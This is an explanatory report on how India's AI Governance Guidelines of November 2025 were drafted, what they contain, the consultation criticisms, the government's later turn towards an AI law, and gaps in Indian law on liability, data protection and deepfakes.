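# India's AI governance subcommittee and the India AI Governance Guidelines

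## The two committees, their members and the draft report

The India AI Governance Guidelines are a policy document, without legal force, on how the Indian government intends to govern artificial intelligence. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY), the lead ministry for AI, released them on 5 November 2025. Two committees worked on them in succession, both led by Balaraman Ravindran, a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Madras. A subcommittee formed in November 2023 wrote a draft report, which MeitY released for public comment in January 2025. A drafting committee turned the draft into the Guidelines in the second half of that year. The drafting committee advised against a separate AI law for now and proposed relying on existing statutes, sectoral regulators such as the central bank, and voluntary commitments by companies.

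### Indian AI policy before the committees

NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank, published a National Strategy for AI in 2018 and papers on responsible AI in 2021. NBR, an American research institute that studies Asia, sees a consistent concern with safe and trustworthy systems from the 2018 strategy to the 2025 draft report. The government was less consistent on whether to regulate. In April 2023 it told Parliament that it was not considering a law on AI. Around the same time, MeitY published a blueprint for a Digital India Act that provided for the regulation of high-risk AI systems. In March 2024, when the subcommittee was four months old, the government issued an advisory, effective immediately, that directed companies to get its permission before deploying certain AI models in India. Mohanty and Sahu (2024), in *India’s Advance on AI Regulation*, report that the government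 withdrew the advisory after sharp criticism and issued another. The replacement dropped the permission requirement but still called on firms to guard against algorithms that create and spread deepfakes, as ISAS (2024), a South Asia institute in Singapore, noted. One official told Mohanty and Sahu that the first advisory resulted from another agency's influence and was not MeitY's own idea.

### Three bodies, often confused

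In 2023 the government set up an advisory group under Ajay Kumar Sood, the Principal Scientific Adviser (PSA), to develop an India-specific regulatory framework for AI. The group included representatives of the relevant ministries. The subcommittee on "AI Governance and Guidelines Development", chaired by Ravindran, was formed on 9 November 2023 and wrote the draft report. In July 2025, after the public had commented on the draft, MeitY formed the drafting committee, which wrote the Guidelines.

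Accounts conflict on who created the subcommittee. Hindustan Times (2025) and CeRAI's *Advisory Activities*, the page where Ravindran's research centre lists his public appointments, both name MeitY. But the drafting committee wrote in an annexure to MeitY's *India AI Governance Guidelines* that the PSA's group had set up the subcommittee. Mohanty and Sahu describe the subcommittee as convened by MeitY and reporting to the PSA, which is probably the best reading because it would fit both versions.

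Some sources also confuse other details. USISPF (2025), a US-India business forum, gave 9 November 2023 as the date of the advisory group itself. A newspaper report of the launch, *India’s new AI governance guidelines push hands-off approach* (2025), credited the January draft to a "broader group" under Sood and did not mention Ravindran's subcommittee.

MeitY (2025) announced the Guidelines as a product of the IndiaAI Mission, the government programme that pays for computing power, data, models, skills and AI safety work. But the subcommittee began before the government launched the Mission in March 2024, with an initial budget of Rs 10,300 crore (about $1.3 billion) over five years. The second committee wrote its advice when the Mission was already under way. By 31 August 2025, according to figures in the Guidelines, the Mission was offering startups and researchers some 38,000 graphics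 processors at subsidised rates. Its data platform, AIKosh, held 1,500 datasets and 217 models, and the Mission was backing four startups to build Indian foundation models, the large general models on which other applications run.

### Who sat on the drafting committee

MeitY published the names of all eleven people on the drafting committee. Grouped by background, they were:

| Background | Members |
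|---|---|
| Ministries and the IndiaAI Mission | Abhishek Singh, Additional Secretary, MeitY; Kavita Bhatia, Scientist G, MeitY, and chief operating officer of IndiaAI; Abhishek Aggarwal, Scientist D, MeitY; Avinash Agarwal, Deputy Director General, Department of Telecommunications; Shreeppriya Gopalakrishnan, DGM, IndiaAI |
| Academia | Balaraman Ravindran, professor, IIT Madras (chairman) |
| Government think tank | Debjani Ghosh, Distinguished Fellow, NITI Aayog; Amlan Mohanty, Non-Resident Fellow, NITI Aayog |
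| Law | Rahul Matthan, partner, Trilegal |
| Industry | Sharad Sharma, co-founder, iSPIRT; Kalika Bali, adviser on safe and trusted AI, IndiaAI |

The annexure lists Bali as an adviser to IndiaAI, but the ministry's press release of the same day described her as a Senior Principal Researcher at Microsoft Research India. Five of the eleven members worked for a ministry or the government's own AI effort, or six if Bali is counted as an IndiaAI adviser. None of the eleven was affiliated with a digital-rights organisation.

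In the annexure, MeitY named only three members of the earlier subcommittee: Ravindran, Ghosh and Sharma. All three went on to the drafting committee, so at least three of the people who wrote the draft also weighed the public's objections to it. This is ordinary practice in government drafting, but it means the review was less of a fresh look than the term "second committee" suggests.

In his paper with Sahu, published a year before the Guidelines, Mohanty advised the government to regulate particular problems such as deepfakes rather than the underlying technology. He also wanted the law's categories for online platforms rewritten to reflect the AI value chain of developers, deployers and users. Both recommendations are in the Guidelines, and the German broadcaster DW described him as one of the Guidelines' lead authors. He has also held a research post at Ravindran's centre, according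 to the biographical note in *AI Governance In South Asia*.

Ravindran heads the department of data science and AI at IIT Madras and its Centre for Responsible AI (CeRAI), a non-profit centre that does both technical and policy research. He has sat on many of the bodies that shape Indian AI policy. He was a member of the PSA's advisory group and chaired the subcommittee under it. He also chaired an earlier PSA task force on cybersecurity and AI, and he joined a committee on deepfakes after a court ordered the government to appoint members to it. He served on the committee of the Reserve Bank of India, the central bank, that drew up a framework for AI in finance, and the drafting committee took its guiding principles from that framework. In April 2026 MeitY (2026) listed him as a member of the new Technology and Policy Expert Committee, which advises on carrying out the policy.

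At the launch, Ravindran told reporters that the committee had avoided the word "regulation" in the title because it did not want people to see the document as "something that throttles AI adoption in India". He said the aim was as much to enable adoption as to govern it.

### The approach of the draft report

The subcommittee finished its work well before MeitY released the report on 6 January 2025. Hindustan Times had reported on the contents in October 2024, and in November Mohanty and Sahu described the report as still unpublished.

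The subcommittee declined to define AI, arguing that a rigid definition would not suit rules meant to last. It started from a list of principles drawn from the AI principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, and from Indian work by NITI Aayog and the software industry association NASSCOM. The list included privacy and security, "human-centred values" and "do no harm", inclusive and sustainable innovation, and "digital by design" governance.

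To make the principles usable, the subcommittee proposed looking at an AI system over its whole lifecycle, because the risks differ between development, deployment and diffusion, the stage when systems spread into wide use. It also asked regulators to take an ecosystem view, which means considering together the people the data describe, the data suppliers, the developers, the deployers and the end users. For example, a regulator who looks only at the developer of a medical tool will miss a fault that arises when a hospital uses the tool on patients unlike those in the training data.

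The subcommittee's third idea, which it called a techno-legal approach, was for designers to build legal requirements into a system so that the technology helps enforce them. For example, an audit trail showing which company altered a model, and when, would help a regulator work out who was responsible for a harm.

The subcommittee wanted regulators to make minimising harm their "core focus". It compared entity-based regulation, which requires a company to get a licence or authorisation before it may operate, with activity-based regulation, which applies to what a system does and the sector in which it does it. Under the activity-based approach, a credit-scoring tool would be subject to financial rules whoever had built it. The subcommittee thought a combination was possible but preferred to start with activity-based rules, since they bear more directly on harm. The report also reviewed gaps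 in existing law and proposed a coordinating committee, a technical secretariat and a database of AI incidents.

In *India's AI Governance Guidelines Report*, Sriya Sridhar (2025), who teaches law in Chennai, welcomed much of this but doubted that the parts fitted together. Sridhar pointed out that other governments had used these approaches for different ends. Principles without a statute are the British model, which aims at flexibility. Rules by entity and activity are closer to the European Union's AI Act, which places legal duties on companies and bans some uses. The techno-legal approach might mean a duty on companies to design systems in a certain way, or it might only mean better software for regulators. The subcommittee had not said which it meant, and that choice determines whether companies would have any obligations. Sridhar also feared that the report's repeated preference for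 voluntary commitments would weaken the rest.

The objection seems too strong. A government can publish general principles, let each sector's regulator apply them to particular activities, and also use technical tools. The drafting committee later proposed roughly that. But Sridhar was right that the subcommittee had put off a decision. It named harm as the target of regulation without choosing a legal instrument to reduce it, and readers could take its report as either the beginnings of a European-style statute or a case for self-regulation.

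### The consultation

MeitY first set a deadline of 27 January 2025 for public comments. The Internet Freedom Foundation (2025), an Indian digital-rights group, objected that about 20 days was far too short, and it and other organisations pressed for more time. The ministry extended the deadline, and the consultation closed on 27 February, according to IndiaAI, the government's AI portal. More than 2,500 submissions came from government bodies, universities, think tanks, companies, industry associations and individuals. The foundation still objected to the procedure because the ministry had accepted comments only through an online form and had issued its documents only in English. It asked for documents in other languages, public hearings and the publication of every submission.

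The foundation wanted binding rules. It asked the government to base AI policy on Articles 14, 19 and 21 of the Constitution, which protect equality, free expression, and life and personal liberty. It argued that systems for policing or welfare should be treated more strictly than simple chatbots, and that legislation should require external audits and assessments of an algorithm's effects. It also asked for protection against proxy discrimination, in which a system treats people differently based on data that stand in for caste or religion, and for rules on the algorithms that assign work and set pay for delivery riders and drivers.

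The Internet Governance Project (2025), a research group at the Georgia Institute of Technology, took nearly the opposite view. It called AI "a marketing term" for many kinds of computing applications and urged the subcommittee to treat it as an extension of networked computing that needed no new governance apparatus. It argued that contracts between the makers and buyers of a system could settle many questions of liability. Where they could not, the rules should depend on the use. A diagnostic tool might go through a review like that used for medicines, and a navigation system through one like that used in aviation. The group noted that gender discrimination is already illegal in India, whether or not a machine does it. It also wanted policy to do more for domestic innovation and competition.

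The Centre for Internet & Society, an Indian research organisation, commented on the draft heading by heading. It asked the subcommittee to set out the scope of "AI" even if it would not define the term, and to justify a three-stage lifecycle that the centre had not seen in any major publication. It pointed out that one person can have several roles in the ecosystem at once, such as a doctor who tries a diagnostic app on their own data, and said that a list of actors and their liabilities should come with rights and means of redress for the people affected. It doubted the techno-legal approach, citing a blockchain land registry in Andhra Pradesh that had some success but also weakened local institutions and excluded marginalised people. The centre wanted the government to map existing central and state regulation, and to check whether regulators had the capacity to apply it, before turning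 to technology.

SFLC.in, a legal organisation that works on digital freedoms, also filed recommendations and credited the government with trying to build a public discussion.

The foundation and the Internet Governance Project disagreed about how much law India needs, but they and the centre had some complaints in common. All three thought broad principles were of little use by themselves. The foundation thought they needed enforcement, the centre thought they needed detail, and the Internet Governance Project saw little value in principles that did not start from the problems of particular applications. All three also distrusted technology as a means of governance, because it might exclude people without internet access or because tools such as watermarks do little about bias and misuse. The drafting committee kept both the principles and the techno-legal approach, so the consultation does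 not appear to have changed its position on the two points where these critics came closest to agreeing.

### From the draft to the Guidelines

The subcommittee had put minimising risk first, but the drafting committee put innovation first and added guardrails. It replaced the OECD principles and most of the NITI Aayog material with seven principles, or sutras, adapted from the Reserve Bank committee's report of August 2025, including "innovation over restraint". "Do no harm" is not one of the seven, although Sood, who unveiled the document, told the audience it was the guiding principle of the whole framework.

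The Internet Freedom Foundation compared the two committees' texts in The Wire's *Green Light for AI, Orange for Rights*. It found that the subcommittee had at least touched on constitutional morality through NITI Aayog's earlier work, while the drafting committee mentioned fundamental rights only indirectly. It welcomed the drafting committee's more concrete plans for institutions and its softer language on certifying content, as the draft had seemed to call for identity markers on everything that AI generates. The foundation's main requests, for binding duties and a constitutional footing, were not met.

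The newspaper report of the launch called the result a "significantly changed revision", which is fair for the principles and tone, but the method changed much less. The drafting committee kept the subcommittee's preference for activity-based rules, with sectoral regulators governing the uses of AI rather than the technology itself, and still relied on voluntary commitments. Of the submissions described above, the Internet Governance Project's request for more attention to innovation and markets came closest to the final text. Its submission may not have persuaded anyone, though, since MeitY had already asked in its published terms of reference for guidelines to promote "ease of doing business" and the global competitiveness of Indian firms.

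The Guidelines have four parts: the seven sutras, a set of recommendations, an action plan with short-, medium- and long-term steps, and practical guidance for companies and regulators. The recommendations fall under six pillars, grouped in pairs. Infrastructure and capacity building are meant to enable the use of AI, policy and regulation is paired with risk mitigation, and accountability and institutions provide oversight. Two of the six pillars concern the supply of computing power, data and skills rather than regulation, and their proposals include tax rebates and loans for small firms that adopt AI.

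## The case against a separate AI law, and the government's change of position

In November 2025 the drafting committee advised that India did not need a separate AI law "at this stage". Eight months later the senior civil servant at MeitY said it was probably time for one. The committee had based its advice on seven principles and four claims about Indian law, evidence and industry. The government has since dropped some of those claims and kept others.

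### The seven sutras

The Reserve Bank report of August 2025, from which the committee took its sutras, set out a Framework for Responsible and Ethical Enablement of Artificial Intelligence, or FREE-AI, for the financial sector. The drafting committee widened the seven principles to cover every sector and any technology:

- Trust is the Foundation: people will not adopt AI at scale unless they trust the technology, the companies that build it and the institutions that supervise it.
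- People First: humans should keep final control over AI systems as far as possible.
- Innovation over Restraint: policy should encourage adoption, and companies should innovate responsibly.
- Fairness and Equity: developers should design and test systems so that they do not discriminate, including against marginalised communities.
- Accountability: an actor's responsibility should depend on its function, the risk of harm and the care it took.
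- Understandable by Design: users and regulators should get explanations they can follow, as far as the technology allows.
- Safety, Resilience and Sustainability: systems should have safeguards and early warnings, and developers should favour small models that use fewer resources.

The principle "Innovation over Restraint" is weaker than its name suggests. In the text that MeitY published, the committee preferred responsible innovation to "cautionary restraint" only "all other things being equal". Read literally, this means that if two rules would prevent the same amount of harm, a regulator should choose the one that lets more companies build and use AI. It does not justify accepting more harm in exchange for more innovation.

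The sutra favours innovation when other things are equal, but they seldom are, and often nobody knows whether they are. A regulator who suspects but cannot prove that a lending model is unfair still has to decide whether to restrict it. The preference for innovation puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict the model. The sutra therefore has the most effect where evidence is weakest, and the committee thought India had little evidence on AI harms.

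### The argument against a separate law

Put in order, the committee's argument was:

1. Existing laws already reach many of the harms that AI causes.
2. India has little data of its own on those harms and should collect it to guide new rules.
3. Heavy compliance duties would slow the adoption of AI, which India needs for growth.
4. Voluntary measures can reduce the risks for now, and regulators can make some of them mandatory later.

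The committee concluded that India did not need a separate AI law "given the current assessment of risks", but it did not rule one out. Its action plan lists amendments to existing laws as a medium-term step and new laws as a long-term step, without dates for either.

The committee matched seven kinds of harm to statutes to show that existing law applies to AI. A deepfake that impersonates someone may be an offence under the Information Technology Act (IT Act) of 2000 and the criminal code. The Consumer Protection Act covers misleading advertisements about how reliable an AI service is. For recruitment tools that discriminate, the committee listed four acts that together cover disability, transgender people, wages, and the Scheduled Castes and Tribes. None of them deals with religion, one of the grounds on which the Internet Freedom Foundation had asked for protection.

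Jeet Pattanaik (2026), in *From Guidelines to Law*, an op-ed for the Review of Democracy, gave an example that the committee's list does not cover. A widow in Hyderabad lost her subsidised rice because Samagra Vedika, a welfare database run by the state of Telangana, confused her late husband, a rickshaw puller, with a car owner of a similar name. The state dropped thousands of families this way and left them to prove they were poor. No law required an official to explain or review the decision. Pattanaik complained that nearly all of India's AI rules are aimed at platforms and private companies, and hardly any at the state. He also objected that a single ministry writes most of them under the IT Act without a vote in Parliament, so it can withdraw them as easily as it issues them, citing the permission requirement of March 2024, which lasted about two weeks.

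Existing law does help some victims. *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*, Shivangi Nadkarni's column for the privacy association IAPP, describes a Bombay High Court order of 5 August 2026. The court told social media platforms to remove deepfakes that falsely linked a Union minister, Nitin Gadkari, and his family to impropriety over an ethanol programme. India has no deepfake statute, so courts in such cases have relied on older protections for reputation and dignity. But the court also asked why the platforms had no effective process of their own. Without one, victims have to sue, which is far harder for a family that has lost its rations than for a cabinet minister.

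The committee had foreseen some of this. It called for an urgent review of existing statutes, citing the law against prenatal sex tests as an example, since an AI model that reads scans could be misused to reveal the sex of a foetus. It accepted that the government might have to add rights or obligations where current rules fail. It also recommended that organisations deploying AI set up accessible complaint channels, which would have helped the widow if Telangana had been required to have one. For the state's own use of AI, though, its main remedy was training, because it said officials often lack the technical knowledge to judge the systems they buy.

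The committee said that policymakers needed empirical data on AI harms, and it proposed a national database to which companies could report incidents without fear of penalties. It did not claim that AI rarely harms Indians. Some evidence of harm was already public. Al Jazeera had reported on the Telangana families in 2024. The Home Ministry told a parliamentary committee that criminals were using AI for voice clones, phishing emails, adaptive malware and sexual blackmail, according to the Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology's *Impact of Emergence of Artificial Intelligence and Related Issues* (2026).

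None of this is a count of incidents, so the committee was right that good statistics were missing, but its plan to collect them through voluntary reporting is less convincing. A company loses nothing by not reporting, so a database with few entries would not show that there was little harm. The committee argued that confidentiality and freedom from penalties would encourage companies to report. That is plausible for small failures, but much less so for a serious one that could lead to a lawsuit.

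The claim that compliance would slow adoption has the least support. The committee itself attributed slow uptake in farming, education, healthcare and public services to poor infrastructure and a lack of resources. The parliamentary committee named computing power, skills and data as three barriers to large-scale use, and considered data the most serious. Neither body listed regulation among the main obstacles. This suggests that other things mattered more, but it does not refute the claim, because India had no AI law that could have slowed adoption.

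Rules can also help adoption. S. Krishnan, the secretary of MeitY, wrote in his foreword to the Guidelines that without robust trust and safety measures, the government's spending on AI might impede the use of AI. A separate law need not be burdensome. In its annexure on foreign law, the committee described a Japanese act of May 2025 that relies on voluntary compliance, and a South Korean one with "moderate enforcement" through administrative fines. Compliance costs are a good argument against licences and compulsory approvals, but not against a light statute. Pattanaik wanted India to borrow the European Union's grading of systems by risk while avoiding Europe's mistakes in applying it.

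Pattanaik objected that voluntary measures cannot create rights. He cited the Global Index on Responsible AI, which found in 2026 that most countries of the Global South have only soft law, meaning frameworks that set a direction but cannot hold anyone to account. The committee acknowledged that voluntary frameworks lack legal enforceability, but wrote that they can change quickly as risks change and can supply evidence for binding rules later. It expected some of them to become mandatory "as the industry matures", but did not say how it would judge maturity, so a company could not tell from the Guidelines what would end the voluntary period, or when.

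### Voluntary measures, incentives and sandboxes

The voluntary measures range from written principles to outside audits. The committee's examples included a playbook for developers by NASSCOM, a fairness standard from the government's Telecommunication Engineering Centre, and the code of conduct for advanced AI that the G7 adopted in its Hiroshima process. The committee wanted the measures to be proportionate to risk. A low-risk application might need only a transparency report and a way to complain, while one in health or finance might need more safeguards.

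Since nobody can enforce a voluntary code in court, the committee suggested other kinds of pressure. Companies would publish transparency reports with the results of red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail), impact assessments or the steps they had taken to reduce risk. Competitors and civil society would watch for violations, and parliamentary committees could question firms. The committee also proposed self-certification, but described it as having auditors or standards bodies validate the results, which is closer to outside certification. It suggested that MeitY publish a schedule for compliance with these measures within nine to twelve months.

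The transparency reports have a large exception. If a report contains sensitive or proprietary information, the company should share it confidentially with the regulator. Test results for a commercial model are often proprietary, so competitors and civil society might see little of what they would need to scrutinise the company.

The committee also recommended rewards for companies that adopt the measures. The government could give them certificates, ratings or endorsements, and supply toolkits that make compliance easier. Firms that innovate responsibly could receive venture capital, and firms with voluntary safeguards could get access to regulatory sandboxes.

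A regulatory sandbox is a controlled setting where a company can test a product under relaxed rules. India's insurance regulator has had one since 2019. In the committee's version, companies would get "reasonable legal immunities" during the test and in return would publish what they tested, which guardrails they applied and what risks they observed. The action plan calls for pilots in high-risk domains in the medium term.

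Legal immunity for tests is the most concrete exchange in the Guidelines, because the public gives up some legal protection and gets evidence in return. That evidence would also help with the shortage of data. The committee left open what "reasonable" immunity covers and who would compensate a person harmed during a test. A regulator can waive its own rules, but it probably cannot waive a criminal statute or a citizen's right to sue unless Parliament lets it. The scheme's strongest incentive might therefore require legislation, which the scheme was designed to avoid.

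### Infrastructure and training as governance

The committee defined governance broadly enough to include education, infrastructure and diplomacy as well as regulation. This definition covers the IndiaAI Mission's subsidised graphics processors, which numbered 38,231 by August 2025. MeitY told the parliamentary committee that users pay less than Rs 65 an hour for them, compared with more than Rs 200 on the world market. For training, the government was supporting more than 500 doctoral fellows, 5,000 postgraduates and 8,000 undergraduates.

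Calling all of these programmes governance makes the safety effort look larger than it is. They can support safety work, since a developer needs representative test data to check whether a model treats Indian users fairly, and large-scale safety tests need processors. But the subsidy does not depend on anyone running such tests. The government allotted Rs 4,563 crore, or 44% of the Mission's budget, to computing capacity, and Rs 20.46 crore, about 0.2%, to Safe and Trusted AI, the part of the Mission that pays for safety work.

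### "Do not allow unrestricted deployment"

On 19 December 2025 Jitin Prasada, the junior minister for electronics and IT, described the Guidelines in firmer terms to the Rajya Sabha, the upper house of Parliament. They "do not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI systems", according to the Ministry of Electronics & IT's statement, *India AI Governance Guidelines do not allow unrestricted deployment* (2025).

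The Guidelines do not support this. They have no legal force, so they cannot prohibit a company from deploying anything. They also do not define which systems are high-risk, because the committee left that to a risk classification that the government had yet to develop. The committee advised regulators to avoid mandatory approvals and licensing conditions unless the regulators considered them necessary. It did recommend that the government require human oversight in sensitive sectors, but that recommendation does not bind companies.

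Prasada said much the same later in his statement. He told the house that the Guidelines introduce no new statutory mechanisms, such as independent audits or appeals, and rely on existing laws and sectoral regulators. He added that India did not need a horizontal AI law, one that applies across all sectors, "at this stage". His first claim is defensible only if it means that other laws restrict some uses of AI. A bank's credit model, for instance, has to comply with the Reserve Bank's rules on lending. Those restrictions existed before MeitY issued the Guidelines and would remain if it withdrew them.

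### Comparison with other jurisdictions

The committee's survey of foreign law was partly out of date when MeitY published it. It described Canada's AI bill as still under review in Parliament, although the bill had lapsed in January 2025. A news explainer, *Indias AI governance guidelines*, contrasted the EU's single law with the United States, where several states have AI laws but Congress has not passed a general one. The table also covers Britain and China.

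| Jurisdiction | General AI law | How the government regulates AI |
|---|---|---|
| India | None; a minister promised a consultation in October 2026 | Existing statutes, sectoral regulators and voluntary measures, with binding rules on synthetic content since February 2026 |
| European Union | The AI Act, in force since August 2024 and applied in stages | Grades systems by risk, bans some uses and puts duties on high-risk systems, with penalties |
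| United Kingdom | None | Existing regulators apply shared principles in their own sectors |
| United States | None at federal level | State laws on matters such as bias in hiring; a presidential order of December 2025 opposes further state laws |
| China | No single statute | Binding rules for particular technologies, such as recommendation algorithms and generative AI, and compulsory labels on AI-generated content |

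India's general approach is closest to Britain's. Its first binding rules specific to AI, on labelling deepfakes, are more like China's because they regulate a single technology in detail.

### The move towards legislation

The parliamentary committee, chaired by Nishikant Dubey, presented its report on 30 March 2026. It recommended that the government explore a comprehensive law to prevent the misuse of AI and consider age restrictions for certain platforms, according to PRS Legislative Research's *Standing Committee Report Summary*. The government does not have to follow such recommendations, and parts of the report were already out of date. The committee urged MeitY to hurry with its draft rules on synthetic content, but MeitY had already issued the final rules in February.

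The report also shows that one part of the government was still counting on new legislation for AI around the time that another was telling Parliament that existing law was enough. In the section on the Home Ministry's evidence, the members recorded that a Digital India Act was being drafted to replace the IT Act and to deal with "emerging issues of AI". MeitY had suggested such an act in 2023.

In June Ashwini Vaishnaw, the minister for electronics and IT, told the news agency PTI that the IT Act long predated the rapid rise of AI and that India might need a new legal framework. Krishnan, who had written the foreword to the Guidelines eight months earlier, went further on 3 July. He said existing law had been adequate for the first concerns about deepfakes, but "probably the time has come to look at a separate legislation". The Pioneer's *Time has come for separate AI law, says IT Secretary*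 (2026) reported that he would give no date, since his ministry could only prepare a draft. Nadkarni noted that on 9 July Krishnan said the government would begin consulting interested groups and drafting.

On 8 October, Vaishnaw said that the government would publish a consultation paper on AI regulation within a month, with safety as its most important subject and deepfakes as a particular concern. According to IANS's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026), he also said that legislation alone could not govern AI, that India needed "a techno-legal solution", and that industry would have to take primary responsibility for addressing the risks. Hindustan Times' *Govt to issue consultation paper on a new AI law* (2026) reported that on 23 October he said the risks had crossed a threshold and now required a law. The paper was by then due in the "coming weeks".

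The government had thus abandoned the committee's conclusion and two of the claims behind it. It no longer held that existing statutes were enough, citing the age of the IT Act, and it was no longer willing to rely on voluntary measures until the industry matured. It kept the techno-legal approach, and Vaishnaw's promise in June to balance innovation and regulation showed that it was still concerned about slowing innovation.

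The committee had wanted data on harm in India to guide new rules, and a threshold of risk sounds like a finding of that kind. But Vaishnaw did not say what had prompted the change, according to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026). He also set out no draft obligations for the industries he named as rapid adopters. The dangers he described, deepfakes and cyberattacks, were already in the Guidelines in November 2025. The committee had called deepfakes "a growing menace" that required immediate action, and the government had since tightened the rules on them. Vaishnaw's case for a law would be stronger if he had explained what those rules had failed to prevent.

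The ministry did not publish its consultation paper within the month Vaishnaw had promised. On 6 December, Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) reported that the ministry attributed the delay to recent advances in AI. The drafting committee had responded differently to the same problem, arguing that because regulation struggles to keep up with AI, frameworks should be flexible and periodically reviewed. Until the ministry publishes its paper, companies cannot tell whether it is considering a law for all uses of AI, like the EU's, or a narrower one on safety and deepfakes.

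## Gaps in existing law: liability, personal data, copyright and deepfakes

In its draft report, the subcommittee looked for gaps in existing law in four main areas: deepfakes, cybersecurity, intellectual property and bias. It thought the law on malicious deepfakes was sufficient but the technology to detect them before they did serious harm was missing, according to Rishikaa and Singh (2025) in *MeitY has issued a Report on AI Governance Guidelines Development*, a summary by an Indian law firm. The subcommittee wanted to strengthen how existing cybersecurity rules apply to AI systems, asked for legal clarity on copyright, and left open whether current laws could deal with biased systems. Rishikaa and Singh complained that it mentioned the key issues without exploring them or offering definite solutions.

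The drafting committee responded mostly by listing existing laws. One annexure to the Guidelines sets out the statutes and regulators' rules that may apply to AI. The committee's table of harms and statutes places AI-generated sexual images of children under the law on sexual offences against children, and market manipulation by trading algorithms under securities and banking law. For cybersecurity, the committee cited 2022 directions that require organisations to report incidents within six hours and keep their logs for 180 days. These lists show that India has laws on these subjects, but the laws may still fail when software does something that legislators expected a person to do.

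The committee's example of such a gap is the Pre-Conception and Pre-Natal Diagnostic Techniques Act, which Parliament passed in 1994 to stop families from aborting female foetuses. The act bars anyone from telling a pregnant woman or her relatives the sex of the foetus. The authorities enforce it largely through clinics, which must register and keep records of their scans. A registered clinic could lawfully scan a foetus to check its heart and give the family the image. If a relative then uploaded the image to an AI model that revealed the sex, the clinic would have done nothing wrong, and an inspector would find nothing in its records. It is doubtful that the model's developer "communicated" the sex under the act, and a developer abroad would be hard to prosecute anyway. To close the gap, Parliament would have to decide who must prevent such disclosures, perhaps by requiring developers of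 medical imaging models to block them. The committee proposed no such amendment.

### Liability and immunity

The Information Technology Act of 2000 uses the term "intermediary" to divide responsibility for online content. An intermediary is anyone who receives, stores or transmits an electronic record on behalf of another person, or provides a service related to that record. Telecom companies, search engines and cyber cafes all qualify. Under section 79, an intermediary is not liable for unlawful third-party content if it does not start the transmission, choose who receives it, or select or modify what it contains. It must also follow the government's due-diligence rules and take down unlawful material when a court or the government orders it to.

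Suppose a bank runs a customer-service chatbot on a language model licensed from another company. A supplier asks the chatbot why a payment from a shopkeeper who banks there has not arrived. The chatbot makes up a reason, saying that the bank has frozen the shopkeeper's account for fraud. The supplier stops delivering to her, and she sues the bank for defamation.

Section 79 would probably not protect the bank. The bank could argue that it is an intermediary, since it received the supplier's question and provided a service with respect to it, but the section covers only content that comes from someone else, and no third party wrote the sentence about fraud. Arguing that the developer's model generated the sentence would probably fail too, because the bank's own system assembled the answer and so helped to select its contents. The bank's best point is that the supplier started the exchange,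 but it has to meet all the section's conditions. The developer has much the same problem, since its model generated the words. MeitY's drafting committee took a similar view, suggesting that systems which produce or alter content would often fall outside section 79.

Even without the immunity, the bank is liable only if the shopkeeper proves defamation. Criminal defamation requires that the accused intended to harm a person's reputation, or knew or had reason to believe that the words would harm it. This is hard to prove when nobody at the bank wrote or read the sentence. A civil suit is more promising but slow.

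The committee wanted the IT Act amended to define the roles of developers, deployers and users, and it favoured graded liability, which applies the accountability sutra's tests of function, risk and care. In the shopkeeper's case, the division might look like this:

| Actor | Function | What would increase its responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Built the model but does not run the chatbot | It knew that the model often invents facts about people and did not warn the bank |
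| Bank | Offered the chatbot to the public and let it answer questions about payments | It did not test the chatbot on questions about customers or block accusations of fraud |
| Supplier | Asked an ordinary question | It tricked the chatbot into the accusation, or spread it further |

The bank would probably bear most of the responsibility, since finance is a sensitive sector and the bank could most easily have prevented the answer. But the committee did not say whether the shopkeeper could recover her whole loss from the bank, which could then reclaim a share from the developer, or would have to sue each for its part. This matters more to her than the exact shares, especially if the developer is abroad.

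The bank's regulator might also be lenient. The Reserve Bank committee that supplied the sutras had urged a "tolerant" stance in finance towards "first time/one-off aberrations". The drafting committee cited this advice, noting that AI systems can cause harm despite reasonable precautions. But it left enforcement strategy to each regulator and added that the rule of law was paramount. Leniency is sensible if it encourages banks to admit errors early. It is less clear what counts as a single error, since one fault in a model could lead a bank to reject thousands of loan applications before anyone noticed. Leniency would also not compensate the shopkeeper.

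The committee's main proposal for victims was a complaints procedure, known in India as grievance redressal. It said companies should make the procedure easy to find, offer it in several languages, respond within a reasonable time and use the complaints to improve their products. Its advice to industry said only that companies should do this, but its recommendations on accountability asked for such procedures to be mandatory. It did not specify a time limit, a right of appeal or a right to compensation. A complaints procedure also works best for people who know that an AI system has harmed them. The shopkeeper, for example, never used the chatbot and would have to learn from the supplier what it had said.

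Mondaq's legal commentary *Marking the Beginning* notes that the Guidelines create no new penalties or offences, and explains this as a way to avoid unnecessary compliance burdens. Data protection, criminal and consumer law therefore still determine the consequences of a harm. Critics object, correctly, that principles without a statute give victims no new remedy, but how much this matters depends on the harm. The shopkeeper already has a claim in defamation, so a new law would help her mainly with proof and delay. A job applicant rejected by a recruitment tool because of their religion may have no claim against a private employer, in which case graded liability would not help because there would be no liability to divide.

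### Personal data and model training

The committee named the Digital Personal Data Protection Act (DPDP Act) as the law that applies when a company trains a model on personal data without consent. Parliament had passed the act in August 2023, but it was not yet in force because the government had not issued the rules needed to apply it. MeitY issued them in mid-November 2025, about a week after it released the Guidelines. The provisions on the Data Protection Board, which investigates breaches and imposes penalties, took effect at once. Those on consent managers, the services through which people give and withdraw consent, followed after a year. The main duties on companies begin after 18 months, in May 2027. A person whose data a company used for training in 2026 therefore could not yet rely on the act's main protections, only on the older, narrower ones in the IT Act.

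The committee also listed questions about how the act would apply to AI once in force, including one about public data. According to India Briefing's *DPDP Act* (2026), section 3(c)(ii) exempts personal data that people have made public themselves or that someone else had a legal duty to publish. A developer can use a woman's photograph of herself without her consent if she posted it on an open profile, but the exemption does not apply if a friend posted it without her involvement. Software that collects millions of images from the web cannot reliably distinguish these cases.

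It is also unclear whether modern AI is compatible with purpose limitation, the principle that a company may use personal data only for the purpose for which it obtained them. A hospital that collects X-rays for treatment cannot assume that its patients have agreed to the X-rays being used to train a commercial model. Asking patients properly would be difficult, because a general-purpose model has no single use that a consent form could describe.

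Withdrawn consent creates a further problem. A company can delete a person's record from a database, but it cannot easily remove the record's influence from a trained model, because training spreads it across a very large number of parameters. The company might have to retrain the model without the record, which is expensive. The committee suggested that companies explore machine unlearning, methods for removing the influence of particular data without full retraining.

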